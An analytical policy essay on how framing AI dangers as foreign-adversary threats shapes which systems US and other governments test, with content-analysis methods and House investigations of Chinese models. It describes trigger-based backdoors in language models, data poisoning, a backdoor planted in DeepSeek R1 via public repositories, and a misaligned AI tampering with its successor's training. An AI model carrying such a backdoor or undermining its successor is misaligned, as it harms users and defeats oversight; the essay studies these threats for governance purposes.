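# How foreign-adversary framing shapes which AI threats governments assess

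## What foreign-adversary framing is and who assesses AI threats

Foreign-adversary framing is the habit of describing the dangers of artificial intelligence mainly as things that rival states, or companies under their influence, do or might do. In Washington, the rival is usually China. The habit matters because it may affect which AI systems governments test and who they choose to test them.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines a hidden backdoor as training that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears and act normally otherwise. For example, a model might write insecure code only when its input indicates that the code is for government software. The technical fault is the same, has the same effect on the customer, and is just as hard to find whether the model is Chinese or American.

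Responsibility for finding a backdoor may still depend on where it came from. In June 2025 the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the center the task of looking for backdoors in "adversaries' AI systems". It gives no matching task for American systems, although it opens with a general reference to vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and CAISI could presumably act on that. Criminal law also treats backdoors differently depending on who was behind them. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government was involved. If an employee planted the backdoor using legitimate access, prosecutors would probably turn to a computer-fraud law that, as far as Banerjee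 and Aarne know, nobody has tested on such a case. If the company's own management ordered it, there might be no official looking for it.

A test from October 2026 comes close to the Chinese half of this comparison. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code 19% more likely to be hackable when the client was a US defense contractor. Hirundo, which ran the test, publishes its own modified version of the model. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team. Even if the result holds up, it does not show whether anyone created the gap deliberately.

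### Six threat sources

A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route, with what ability and to whom. The "who or what" is the threat source. There are six:

- A foreign state. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison the data on which an American company trains its coding model, and the model then slips flaws into American software.
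- A foreign developer. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other firms of using American models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to acquire some of its abilities. China rejected the charge a day later, the Associated Press (2026) reported.
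- A criminal, or a terrorist group. A ransomware gang uses a model to find a way into a hospital's network.
- A domestic developer. The chief executive of an AI company secretly has engineers train its model to serve the executive's own interests.
- A domestic agency. An agency hands work to AI without showing that the AI can do it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point to the US Department of Government Efficiency, where, they argue, the promise that AI could administer much of the government served to discredit career civil servants.
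- The AI system itself. A model with goals that its developer never intended tampers with the training of its successor. This is one form of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. An engineer who sabotages a model may be a disgruntled employee or a foreign recruit. A model's nationality also doesn't determine who is to blame for what it does. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, rather than Beijing or the developer, planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by leaving malicious text in public code repositories.

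In autumn 2026, somebody broke into several South Korean banks using a Chinese-built hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tool's origin does not show who used it. DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, so their makers cannot recall them. Country-of-origin labels can also hide what a model descends from and what behavior it has inherited, according to Cisco research described in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026).

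### The chain from wording to oversight

If framing affects what governments know about AI, such as whether a model contains a backdoor, it does so indirectly. Official wording would have to influence the evaluation mandate, then the choice of models and tests, then publication, and then oversight.

The evaluation mandate is the law, order or official statement that specifies which AI systems and risks a body is to test. Framing could affect assessments most directly through this mandate. If it names only adversaries' systems, staff must examine those but can choose whether to examine others.

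Evaluators cannot test everything, so their staff must choose. An evaluator that expects trouble from China will plausibly start with Chinese models and design its tests around the faults it expects in them. But a list of tested models that is mostly Chinese might only reflect access. Anyone can examine an open-weight Chinese model without permission, while an outside body generally needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements to get that cooperation.

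Governments decide separately whether to assess a threat and whether to publish the findings. The US record does not fit a simple pattern of publicizing findings about Chinese models and withholding those about American ones. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask about CAISI's recent halt in publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. That same month the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

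Oversight comes last and depends on everything before it, because legislators, courts and reporters can question only what they know about. Governments commonly cite security as a reason to tell them less. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht warned in 2025 that a government that treats AI as a security matter can dismiss outside experts on the grounds that they have not seen the secret capabilities, and can move decisions about risks and benefits out of public reach. Some secrecy is clearly justified, such as withholding working instructions for an attack.

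### Securitization, and two ways of talking about danger

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A securitizing actor, such as an official or an agency, tells an audience that something threatens the survival of an object in need of protection, traditionally the nation-state. If the audience agrees, the actor can do what normal politics would have blocked, such as act in secret or bypass the usual procedures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory to the United States.

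In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. In the terms of securitization theory, the commission was the securitizing actor, Congress was the audience, the United States was the object in need of protection, and the program was the exceptional measure. The recommendation was only a securitizing move. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that such a move succeeds only if publics, legislatures or other stakeholders accept the claim and tolerate the response. The paper also suggests that people accept claims about an abstract threat more easily when they have no direct experience to compare them with.

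Companies also use foreign-adversary framing. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, traced how leading AI companies went from promising benefits for all humanity to warning of what would happen if China developed the technology first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2024 that if China took the lead in AI, it would force foreign companies to share user data and could build new cyberweapons. Werner added that such warnings also reach Chinese leaders, who have strong reason to race harder if they believe the loser faces permanent subjugation.

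The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. A securitization succeeds when the portrayal persuades people, and the portrayal may be true. Showing that Washington has securitized AI therefore doesn't show how dangerous Chinese models are. Governments can also talk about security much more than they act on it. Writing in early 2025, Leicht saw plenty of security language but only small defense contracts, and noted that President Trump had presented a $500 billion private computing investment almost entirely in civilian terms.

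Security language does not always refer to an enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 American documents and statements and distinguish between threat-based language, risk-based language and ordinary politics. The table uses these distinctions, and its last row applies them to the backdoor.

| | Threat-based | Risk-based | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the problem | Direct harm, typically from a named enemy | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something government can measure and adjust |
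| Aim | Defense against the enemy | Better governance and resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| Measures it supports | Secrecy, exceptional powers | Precautions, safety margins | Compromise |
| The backdoor | China may hide a trigger in software that Americans use | Buyers cannot see how any supplier trained its model | How much testing is worth the cost? |

The choice of column affects who gets examined, since only the second description of the backdoor covers an American developer. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that risk-based language can spread a vague, permanent sense of insecurity.

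They found threat-based language mainly in texts from national security bodies, such as the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and risk-based language in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A defense commission writes about adversaries partly because that is its job, so its mandate may explain its wording as much as the reverse. They also raise the possibility that the party in power makes the difference, but consider their evidence for this inconclusive.

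Macrosecuritization widens the object to be protected from one nation to a much larger group, here all of humanity. The best-known AI example is the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In theory, this framing makes a foreign rival a potential partner. In practice, the national framing tends to prevail. Buzan and Wæver suggested in 2009 that people are more loyal to states than to humanity, perhaps because a state can be defined against a clear outsider.

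The two levels can still support the same policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine the United States forcing its AI companies to guard their model weights (the trained parameters) against Chinese theft. The motive would be national rivalry, but the same protections would also keep the weights from terrorists. Security framing overlaps with foreign-adversary framing but is distinct from it, because it can also cover threats other than rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, has separate sections on strategic competition, terrorism and loss of control.

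### The bodies that assess AI threats

The US intelligence community consists of 18 agencies and offices, including the CIA and the NSA, that report to the president and Congress, mostly about foreign powers. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models and helps companies develop voluntary standards.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models and studies their safeguards, but it has no regulatory powers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, does have a regulatory role, supervising providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

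China's Cyberspace Administration regulates online content and the AI services that the public uses. A national standards committee, TC260, writes technical standards and guidance on AI safety. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence, and warns the Chinese public about foreign spying.

Comparing these bodies requires care, because a spy service and a product regulator would describe AI differently even if they agreed on every fact. The terms they use hide some of these differences. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur near one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The term most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American ones. For the Chinese *anquan*, which means both safety and security, it was "stability". The procedures also differed,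 with certification central in the EU texts and the labeling of AI-generated content central in the Chinese ones. These word patterns cannot establish that the vocabulary produced the procedures, but they do show that two governments can both promise "AI safety" and mean different tasks.

### Two readings of the emphasis

On one reading, the framing steers attention. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices with several reasonable answers become yes-or-no questions of national survival. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China has given AI companies an excuse to loosen safety standards for military systems, making those systems easier for an adversary to exploit. They contrast this with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who, during an arms race with the Soviet Union, worked out how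 much risk the public should bear. Leicht adds that some groups have a motive to use security language, which can help big developers shut out newcomers, help defense contractors win business, and perhaps get safety advocates a hearing from Republicans who dislike regulation.

On the other reading, governments emphasize foreign adversaries because that is where the danger lies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compares Chinese AI models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Models would be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them. The committees also cite NIST's finding that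 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Banerjee and Aarne take company executives and misaligned AI seriously as threat sources, but judge nation-states the most likely to tamper with a model, given their resources and their record of attacks on industrial systems. A body can also focus on foreign threats without leaving a gap, provided that another body covers domestic ones.

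Accepting that the foreign danger is real does not commit anyone to a particular policy. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) opposes both a ban on advanced Chinese models and indifference to their security risks.

Both readings predict the same official wording, so more quotations will not decide between them. They differ in what they predict about comparable faults in American systems. If the framing steers attention, an American backdoor as serious as a Chinese one should get less scrutiny. If the framing reflects the danger, then either such faults are rarer in American systems or somebody else is already looking for them.

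## How the weight given to foreign actors can be measured

Researchers usually use content analysis to measure how much officials emphasize foreign adversaries. This method turns texts into counts that other people can check. A researcher chooses the documents and writes a list of labels, called codes, such as "foreign state" or "regulation", with a rule for applying each one. The researcher then attaches codes to passages and counts how often each code appears. A second person independently codes some of the same text to see whether the rules are clear enough for two people to reach the same answers.

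Every one of these steps involves choices that can change the result, as even a very short official text shows.

### Coding one passage by hand

The March *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) has a 15-sentence passage on AI. Each sentence can be coded by which of the six threat sources it mentions, with a seventh code for sentences that mention none. A sentence could count toward "foreign state" if it presents other countries as rivals to the United States in AI.

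Four of the fifteen sentences are about foreign powers. They say that other powers' progress is challenging American advantages, that the American lead is driving those powers to build competitive AI industries, that China is the most capable competitor and aims to take the lead by 2030, and that China is spreading AI at scale with its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. Two are about the AI system itself. One says it is essential that humans keep control of the machines and of how AI is used, and the other says that military and intelligence applications carry risks from AI autonomy. The other nine describe the technology, its uses, the chips it needs or the advantage of being first.

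A stricter rule would also require a sentence to describe some harm or loss to the United States. This would exclude the sentences about rivals building their own industries and about China spreading AI, because neither describes one.

| Threat source | Sentences, looser rule | Sentences, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | 4 | 2 |
| Foreign developer | 0 | 0 |
| Criminal or terrorist group | 0 | 0 |
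| Domestic developer | 0 | 0 |
| Domestic agency | 0 | 0 |
| The AI system itself | 2 | 2 |
| None | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

Foreign states get twice as many sentences as AI itself under the looser counting rule, and the same number under the stricter one. I don't think either rule is wrong.

The zeros for developers are the most reliable figures, since the passage names no AI company of any nationality. The zero for domestic agencies is less certain, because a coder could assign the warning about military and intelligence applications to the agencies that would use them. The law also calls for a report on worldwide threats to national security, so some of the emphasis on foreign states follows from the report's assigned subject.

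The count also depends on where the passage is taken to begin and end. The technology chapter opens with four sentences on AI and quantum computing together, one of which describes the United States and China as competing for leadership. Including them would raise the count for foreign states from four to five under the looser rule. Counting sentences also gives a passing remark the same weight as a serious warning.

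Researchers commonly measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If one coder applied the looser rule to the passage and another applied the stricter rule, they would agree on 13 of the 15 sentences, or 0.87. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each code. In this case it is (4×2 + 2×2 + 9×11) / 15², or 0.49, which makes kappa about 0.74. Many researchers would accept that score, even though the two coders would disagree about whether the passage gives more weight to foreign states than to AI itself, which is what they set out to measure.

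Published studies often report lower agreement. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies acknowledge AI risks, reports kappa values between human coders from 0.43 to 0.72. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act. They agreed most about plain documentation duties and least about which requirements dealt with risks specific to AI. Deciding where a danger comes from is more like identifying AI-specific risks than identifying documentation duties.

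### Security language in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They found the government texts by searching departments' websites for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They drew their first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading, for a total of 30.

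The most common code was "security", with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Control" had 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457 and "threat" 383. "Adversary" had 255, the fewest of the nine codes with listed totals and less than 5% of their combined uses. But "militarization" and "threat" can also involve foreign rivals, so the count for "adversary" alone probably understates how prominent those rivals are in the texts.

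Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted how often two codes appeared together, which is more revealing than the totals. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. In these texts, at least, writers who mentioned an adversary rarely discussed regulation alongside it.

Two official documents show the contrast most clearly. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "militarization" made up 1.60% of all codings and "regulation" 20.32%. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the paper cites as the 2019 interim report, militarization made up 10.67% and regulation 3.34%. By the paper's count, the commission's report also refers to China 696 times.

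The commission's defense mandate may account for much of this gap. The highest share of "militarization" that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give, 43.7%, is for *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a background report by the Congressional Research Service, which informs legislators and recommends no policy. The report's focus on national security may be enough to explain that share.

The corpus is also small, and the researchers chose its documents. Nearly all of it predates 2025, so it cannot show how American officials have described AI since CAISI replaced the AI Safety Institute. Long reports dominate the totals because they contain far more text to code than the one-sentence extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no test of agreement between coders. None of the nine codes with published totals represents a domestic developer or agency,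 so the 255 uses of "adversary" cannot be compared with a count for domestic actors.

### Comparing countries and larger collections

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese documents line by line in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, which is some evidence against the idea that rivalry has left the two countries worrying about different things. But they were looking for common ground, and they didn't code who would cause each risk. Two governments can therefore overlap on a risk such as unreliable AI even if each expects the other to cause it.

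Siddiqui and colleagues' collection has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, includes company papers, and dates from April 2024, before President Trump rescinded Biden's order. They had an editor check samples and settled disagreements by discussion rather than calculating agreement statistics.

Guo and Zhang, who found that word associations differed between texts from the United States, the EU and China, used a computer instead of human coders. They slid a 15-word window along each set of texts and calculated how much more often two terms shared a window than chance would predict. This avoids disagreements between coders, but it can make thin evidence look precise. In the American texts, "robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contained "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once will appear in 15 windows, so the American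 link between the two terms may rest on a single use of "robustness". The European link between "safety" and "health" has much more evidence behind it, with 715 shared windows.

The most central terms in Guo and Zhang's American texts were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system", and none referred to a foreign rival. This result depends on which texts are sampled. Their collection includes Biden's executive order, which is preoccupied with risk. A researcher who sampled the security commission's work instead would find a government preoccupied with China.

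Larger collections should reduce this problem. A team from MIT and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used a language model to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, proposals and standards. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the full set. National security came third among the sectors the documents covered, behind public administration and scientific research.

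In a later analysis of about 1,000 documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that security vulnerabilities and governance failures were among the best-covered risks. Concentration of power, which includes some of the main dangers from domestic developers and agencies, was among the least covered. But most of the documents are American federal texts, many of them only proposals, and the initiative warns that its model tends to count a risk as covered whenever a document contains governance language.

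The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* also records who proposes each measure, who must comply, who enforces it and who monitors its effects. Who must comply doesn't reliably show where the threat comes from. An export control, for example, binds American companies, but the threat it is meant to address may be the Chinese military.

Some studies identify themes instead of counting words. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach coded whole statements, usually about three lines long, and identified "AI nationalism" as one of three recurring themes. This method captures arguments that a count of the word "China" would miss, such as the claim that light regulation is the American way. It does not measure how common the theme was, and Leach was looking specifically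 for signs of industry influence.

### A scoring tool that builds in its answer

The definitions in a scoring tool can determine how much weight foreign actors get before anyone applies it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI bills from 0 to 100 on five subjects, including national security and safety. It defines national security as protecting the United States from "threats posed by adversaries leveraging AI" for purposes such as espionage and cyberwarfare. Under safety, the line on cybersecurity excludes "state-sponsored or military cyber threats".

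If one bill against hidden backdoors is aimed at foreign intelligence services and another at American executives, then under these definitions the first is about national security and the second is about safety. A finding that national security bills focus on adversaries would only repeat the definition.

In practice, the tool does not separate the two subjects. It cuts each document into overlapping chunks of 200 words, then uses a language model to convert each chunk, and each line of the scoring guide, such as "critical infrastructure protection", into numbers that represent its meaning. For each line, it keeps the score of the chunk that matches best. This method detects topics, so a bill to protect power grids from faulty AI would raise the national security score even if it mentioned no foreign actor.

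The 20 documents that Carvão and colleagues had picked as models of safety policy scored an average of 54.7 for national security and 53.3 for safety. Carvão and colleagues see this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since securing systems against attack serves both goals. That is reasonable for their purpose of helping people compare bills, but the overlap is a serious flaw in a measure of the weight given to foreign actors.

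The score also depends on the scorer. The tool gave the AI provisions of an annual US defense authorization act a national security score of 60.21. Using the same scoring guide, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave them 71.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them 38.75. When Carvão and colleagues compared scorers on 883 documents from AGORA, the scorers differed mainly over which documents to classify as safety and which as national security.

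Carvão and colleagues publish their definitions, weights and code, and invite users to substitute their own. A better instrument for this question would code type of harm and threat source separately, so that "backdoor" and "foreign state" could appear together or alone.

### From wording to influence

Even a perfect count would describe only the texts. They would look much the same if the framing steered officials, if it reflected real danger, or if officials had already decided to test Chinese models and needed to explain why. Carvão and colleagues' scores also do not distinguish a provision that restricts something from one that exempts it, and Guo and Zhang acknowledge that written policy can differ from what agencies do.

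Scoring what a document requires helps a little. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks. Only mentioning a risk earned a 1, and a 3 required both concrete provisions and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64. But these scores cover only what the documents say, even about enforcement, and finding out whether framing shapes assessments requires evidence about what the assessors do.

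A change of mandate is one source of evidence. The US institute became CAISI in June 2025 with explicit instructions about adversaries' systems, so a researcher could compare the models it tested, the faults it looked for and the findings it published before and after the change. But Chinese models were also improving quickly at the time, which would have drawn any competent evaluator's attention even without the new instructions.

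Comparison with another country could help separate the effect of the mandate from that of better Chinese models. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese models rose from 10% to 50% of those the American body tested, and from 10% to 30% of those its British counterpart tested. The British rise of 20 points is an estimate of how much the American share would have risen without the mandate. The remaining 20 points of the American rise might then be due to the mandate. The comparison is imperfect because Britain renamed its own institute in February 2025, and a few additional tests could change these percentages considerably.

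A second approach is to compare how different bodies test the same model. The model's faults are the same for everyone, so differences in the tests and the published warnings must come from the evaluators, their methods or their access. A better test would give each body a Chinese model and an American model with the same planted backdoor. If one body examined the Chinese model more thoroughly, that would suggest that the model's origin influenced its work. If possible, the researchers would hide the models' origins in some of the trials. Even then, a body might neglect the American model because another agency was responsible for it, so the comparison would have to cover the whole government.

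How an agency allocates money and staff is better evidence of its priorities than its language, which is easier to fake. For example, an agency might warn about every threat source but assign nearly all its testers to Chinese models. Leicht made a rough version of this comparison in observing that American security rhetoric far outpaced defense contracts in early 2025. A proper test would divide spending and staff time by threat source across all the relevant agencies, then check whether they changed with the wording or with independent evidence of danger. This would be difficult because much intelligence spending is secret, and a team that looks for backdoors may work on several threat sources at once. Differences in spending may also partly reflect ease of access, since open-weight Chinese models are much easier to obtain than unreleased American ones.

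## US intelligence assessments, congressional testimony and company lobbying

Officials and legislators in Washington hear about AI dangers from intelligence agencies, congressional committees and AI companies, among others. All three talk a lot about China, but for different reasons. By law, intelligence agencies focus mostly on foreign threats. Committees can usually choose what to investigate, and companies have commercial interests to protect.

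### The Annual Threat Assessment

The intelligence agencies publish the *Annual Threat Assessment* because Section 617 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires a yearly report on worldwide threats to US national security. An American company could in principle pose such a threat. But the National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and internal security functions, and Executive Order 12333, signed in 1981, restricts how intelligence agencies collect and keep information about Americans. Some agencies, such as the FBI, do have domestic duties, but a CIA analyst who suspected an American AI company of hiding a backdoor could not simply start investigating its executives.

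The assessment does cover Americans when there is a foreign connection. In the 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that the most likely terrorist attack in the United States would come from a lone attacker based in the country, such as the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. It tied such attackers to foreign terrorist propaganda. By the same logic, the assessment would cover an AI engineer who sabotaged a model for Beijing, but not a chief executive who secretly trained a model to serve personal interests.

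But the agencies' remit doesn't fully explain how they treat foreign AI threats, because that treatment has changed from year to year while the remit has stayed the same.

The 2024 edition warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms, protect privacy and prevent dangerous outcomes. It predicted that Russia would try to affect that year's US elections and that China might, and noted that China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations. The 2025 edition discussed AI mainly in relation to China. It said China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to write fake news and imitate people. It also cited pro-China accounts that used AI-generated news anchors in 2024 to stir up arguments about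 immigration and abortion.

In the 2026 assessment, AI got its own section, which includes the advice that humans should keep control of the machines. The assessment still covers the rivalry with China but no longer mentions AI in election interference, even though 2026 was a midterm election year. The word "disinformation" appears once, in a list of Russian tools, with no mention of AI. The pages on cyberattacks cover Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers without mentioning AI, although the AI section briefly notes that the technology could influence cyber operations. The passage on new biological threats lists bioinformatics, synthetic biology and genomic editing, but not AI.

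US intelligence agencies mostly present China as a competitor in AI, and say relatively little about how China or anyone else might use it against Americans. Anyone trying to emphasize foreign AI threats would have started with those uses.

The administration's priorities may explain why the 2026 assessment leaves out AI and elections. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which she accused of helping to justify the suppression of Americans' speech. The assessment also follows the White House in other ways. Its list of top concerns at home begins with organized crime, drugs and migration, and puts competition between major powers after Islamist terrorism. However, the agencies give no reason for the omission, and they may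 still be tracking the issue, because they give policymakers more information in classified briefings.

The heads of the agencies also testify about the assessment at public hearings each year. Legislators choose the questions, so the testimony is a poor guide to how seriously the agencies take AI. In March 2025, for example, senators spent much of the hearing on a Signal group chat in which senior officials had discussed planned strikes on Yemen.

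### The House investigation of Chinese models

Congressional committees can question American executives and subpoena their documents, so when a committee focuses on foreign countries instead, it has usually chosen to. The select committee on the Chinese Communist Party is an exception, because the House created it for that purpose.

On April 16, 2026, the select committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The title presupposed such a campaign, but the witnesses gave somewhat different accounts of China as a rival. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified that China's ambitions exceed its abilities, so it increasingly has to compete by illegitimate means. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, testified that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence and are more interested in putting AI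 to use. If Chan is right, American policymakers should worry less about Beijing reaching superintelligence first and more about how widely Chinese models spread.

The investigation that followed concerned the spread of Chinese AI models. On April 29 the select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and the Homeland Security Committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, both Republicans, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the letters, quoted at length in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), they cited reports that Chinese models had gone from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. They wrote that American companies that adopted the models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

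The chairmen took a softer tone in their July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They recognized that companies might choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and easier customization, or to avoid relying on a few American suppliers. They called for safeguards in proportion to the risk.

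The two committees published their joint report on November 20, with a classified annex. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner made five findings:

- American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model offers the same combination.
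- Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the data on which Chinese developers train.
- Beijing deliberately promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, and Chinese developers have begun to cash in.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behavior and security.

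The committees have good evidence for their first finding. Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. One customized version of Alibaba's Qwen powers the company's AI assistant, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls each day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures would miss nearly all of this use.

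It is less clear whether these companies depend on China. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but it could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees agreed that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. A downloaded model also keeps working if its maker changes the terms for newer versions.

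The committees also found that the Chinese military wants some of the same models. A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers. This is reasonable evidence that the models are useful to an army, but weak evidence that the copy Airbnb uses contains a hidden fault.

In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, made a stronger argument for concern, saying that widespread adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". On this view, an insecure model running inside thousands of products is dangerous whatever its maker intended. By the same reasoning, an insecure American model used that widely would also be dangerous. A model's nationality mainly affects who could exploit it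 and whether an American court could hold its maker to account.

The committees' remedies only partly reflect this. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations. One is an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product, which would help a buyer trace a faulty model from any country. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support an American open-weight alternative. Congress had already begun to consider some of these measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a September bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

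The Homeland Security Committee has also examined dangerous uses of American AI, but usually as a threat from an outside enemy. In December 2025 its subcommittees held a hearing after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its models in a largely autonomous cyberattack. In May 2026 Anthropic showed members how its Mythos model finds software vulnerabilities, and the committee concluded that federal agencies urgently needed to be able to use such models for defense. Two months later, members of both committees took part in a war game about China obtaining similar capabilities. The committee also hosted a closed-door demonstration of "jailbroken" AI, at which Homeland Security researchers described extremists turning to models without safeguards.

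### Hearings on American developers

Other committees have treated American AI companies as the source of the danger. On September 16, 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Republican Josh Hawley held a hearing on the harms of chatbots. The witnesses included Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using Character.AI. A psychologist and an advocate for children's online safety also testified. In November, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard from two psychiatrists and a privacy researcher about the risks and benefits of chatbots.

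These hearings had little in common with the ones on China. Parents described what a specific product had said to their child, and senators treated OpenAI effectively as a defendant, asking what the company knew and why it had not intervened. At the China hearings, where American AI developers appeared as victims, policy specialists discussed what a rival government was doing and how American companies could keep their lead.

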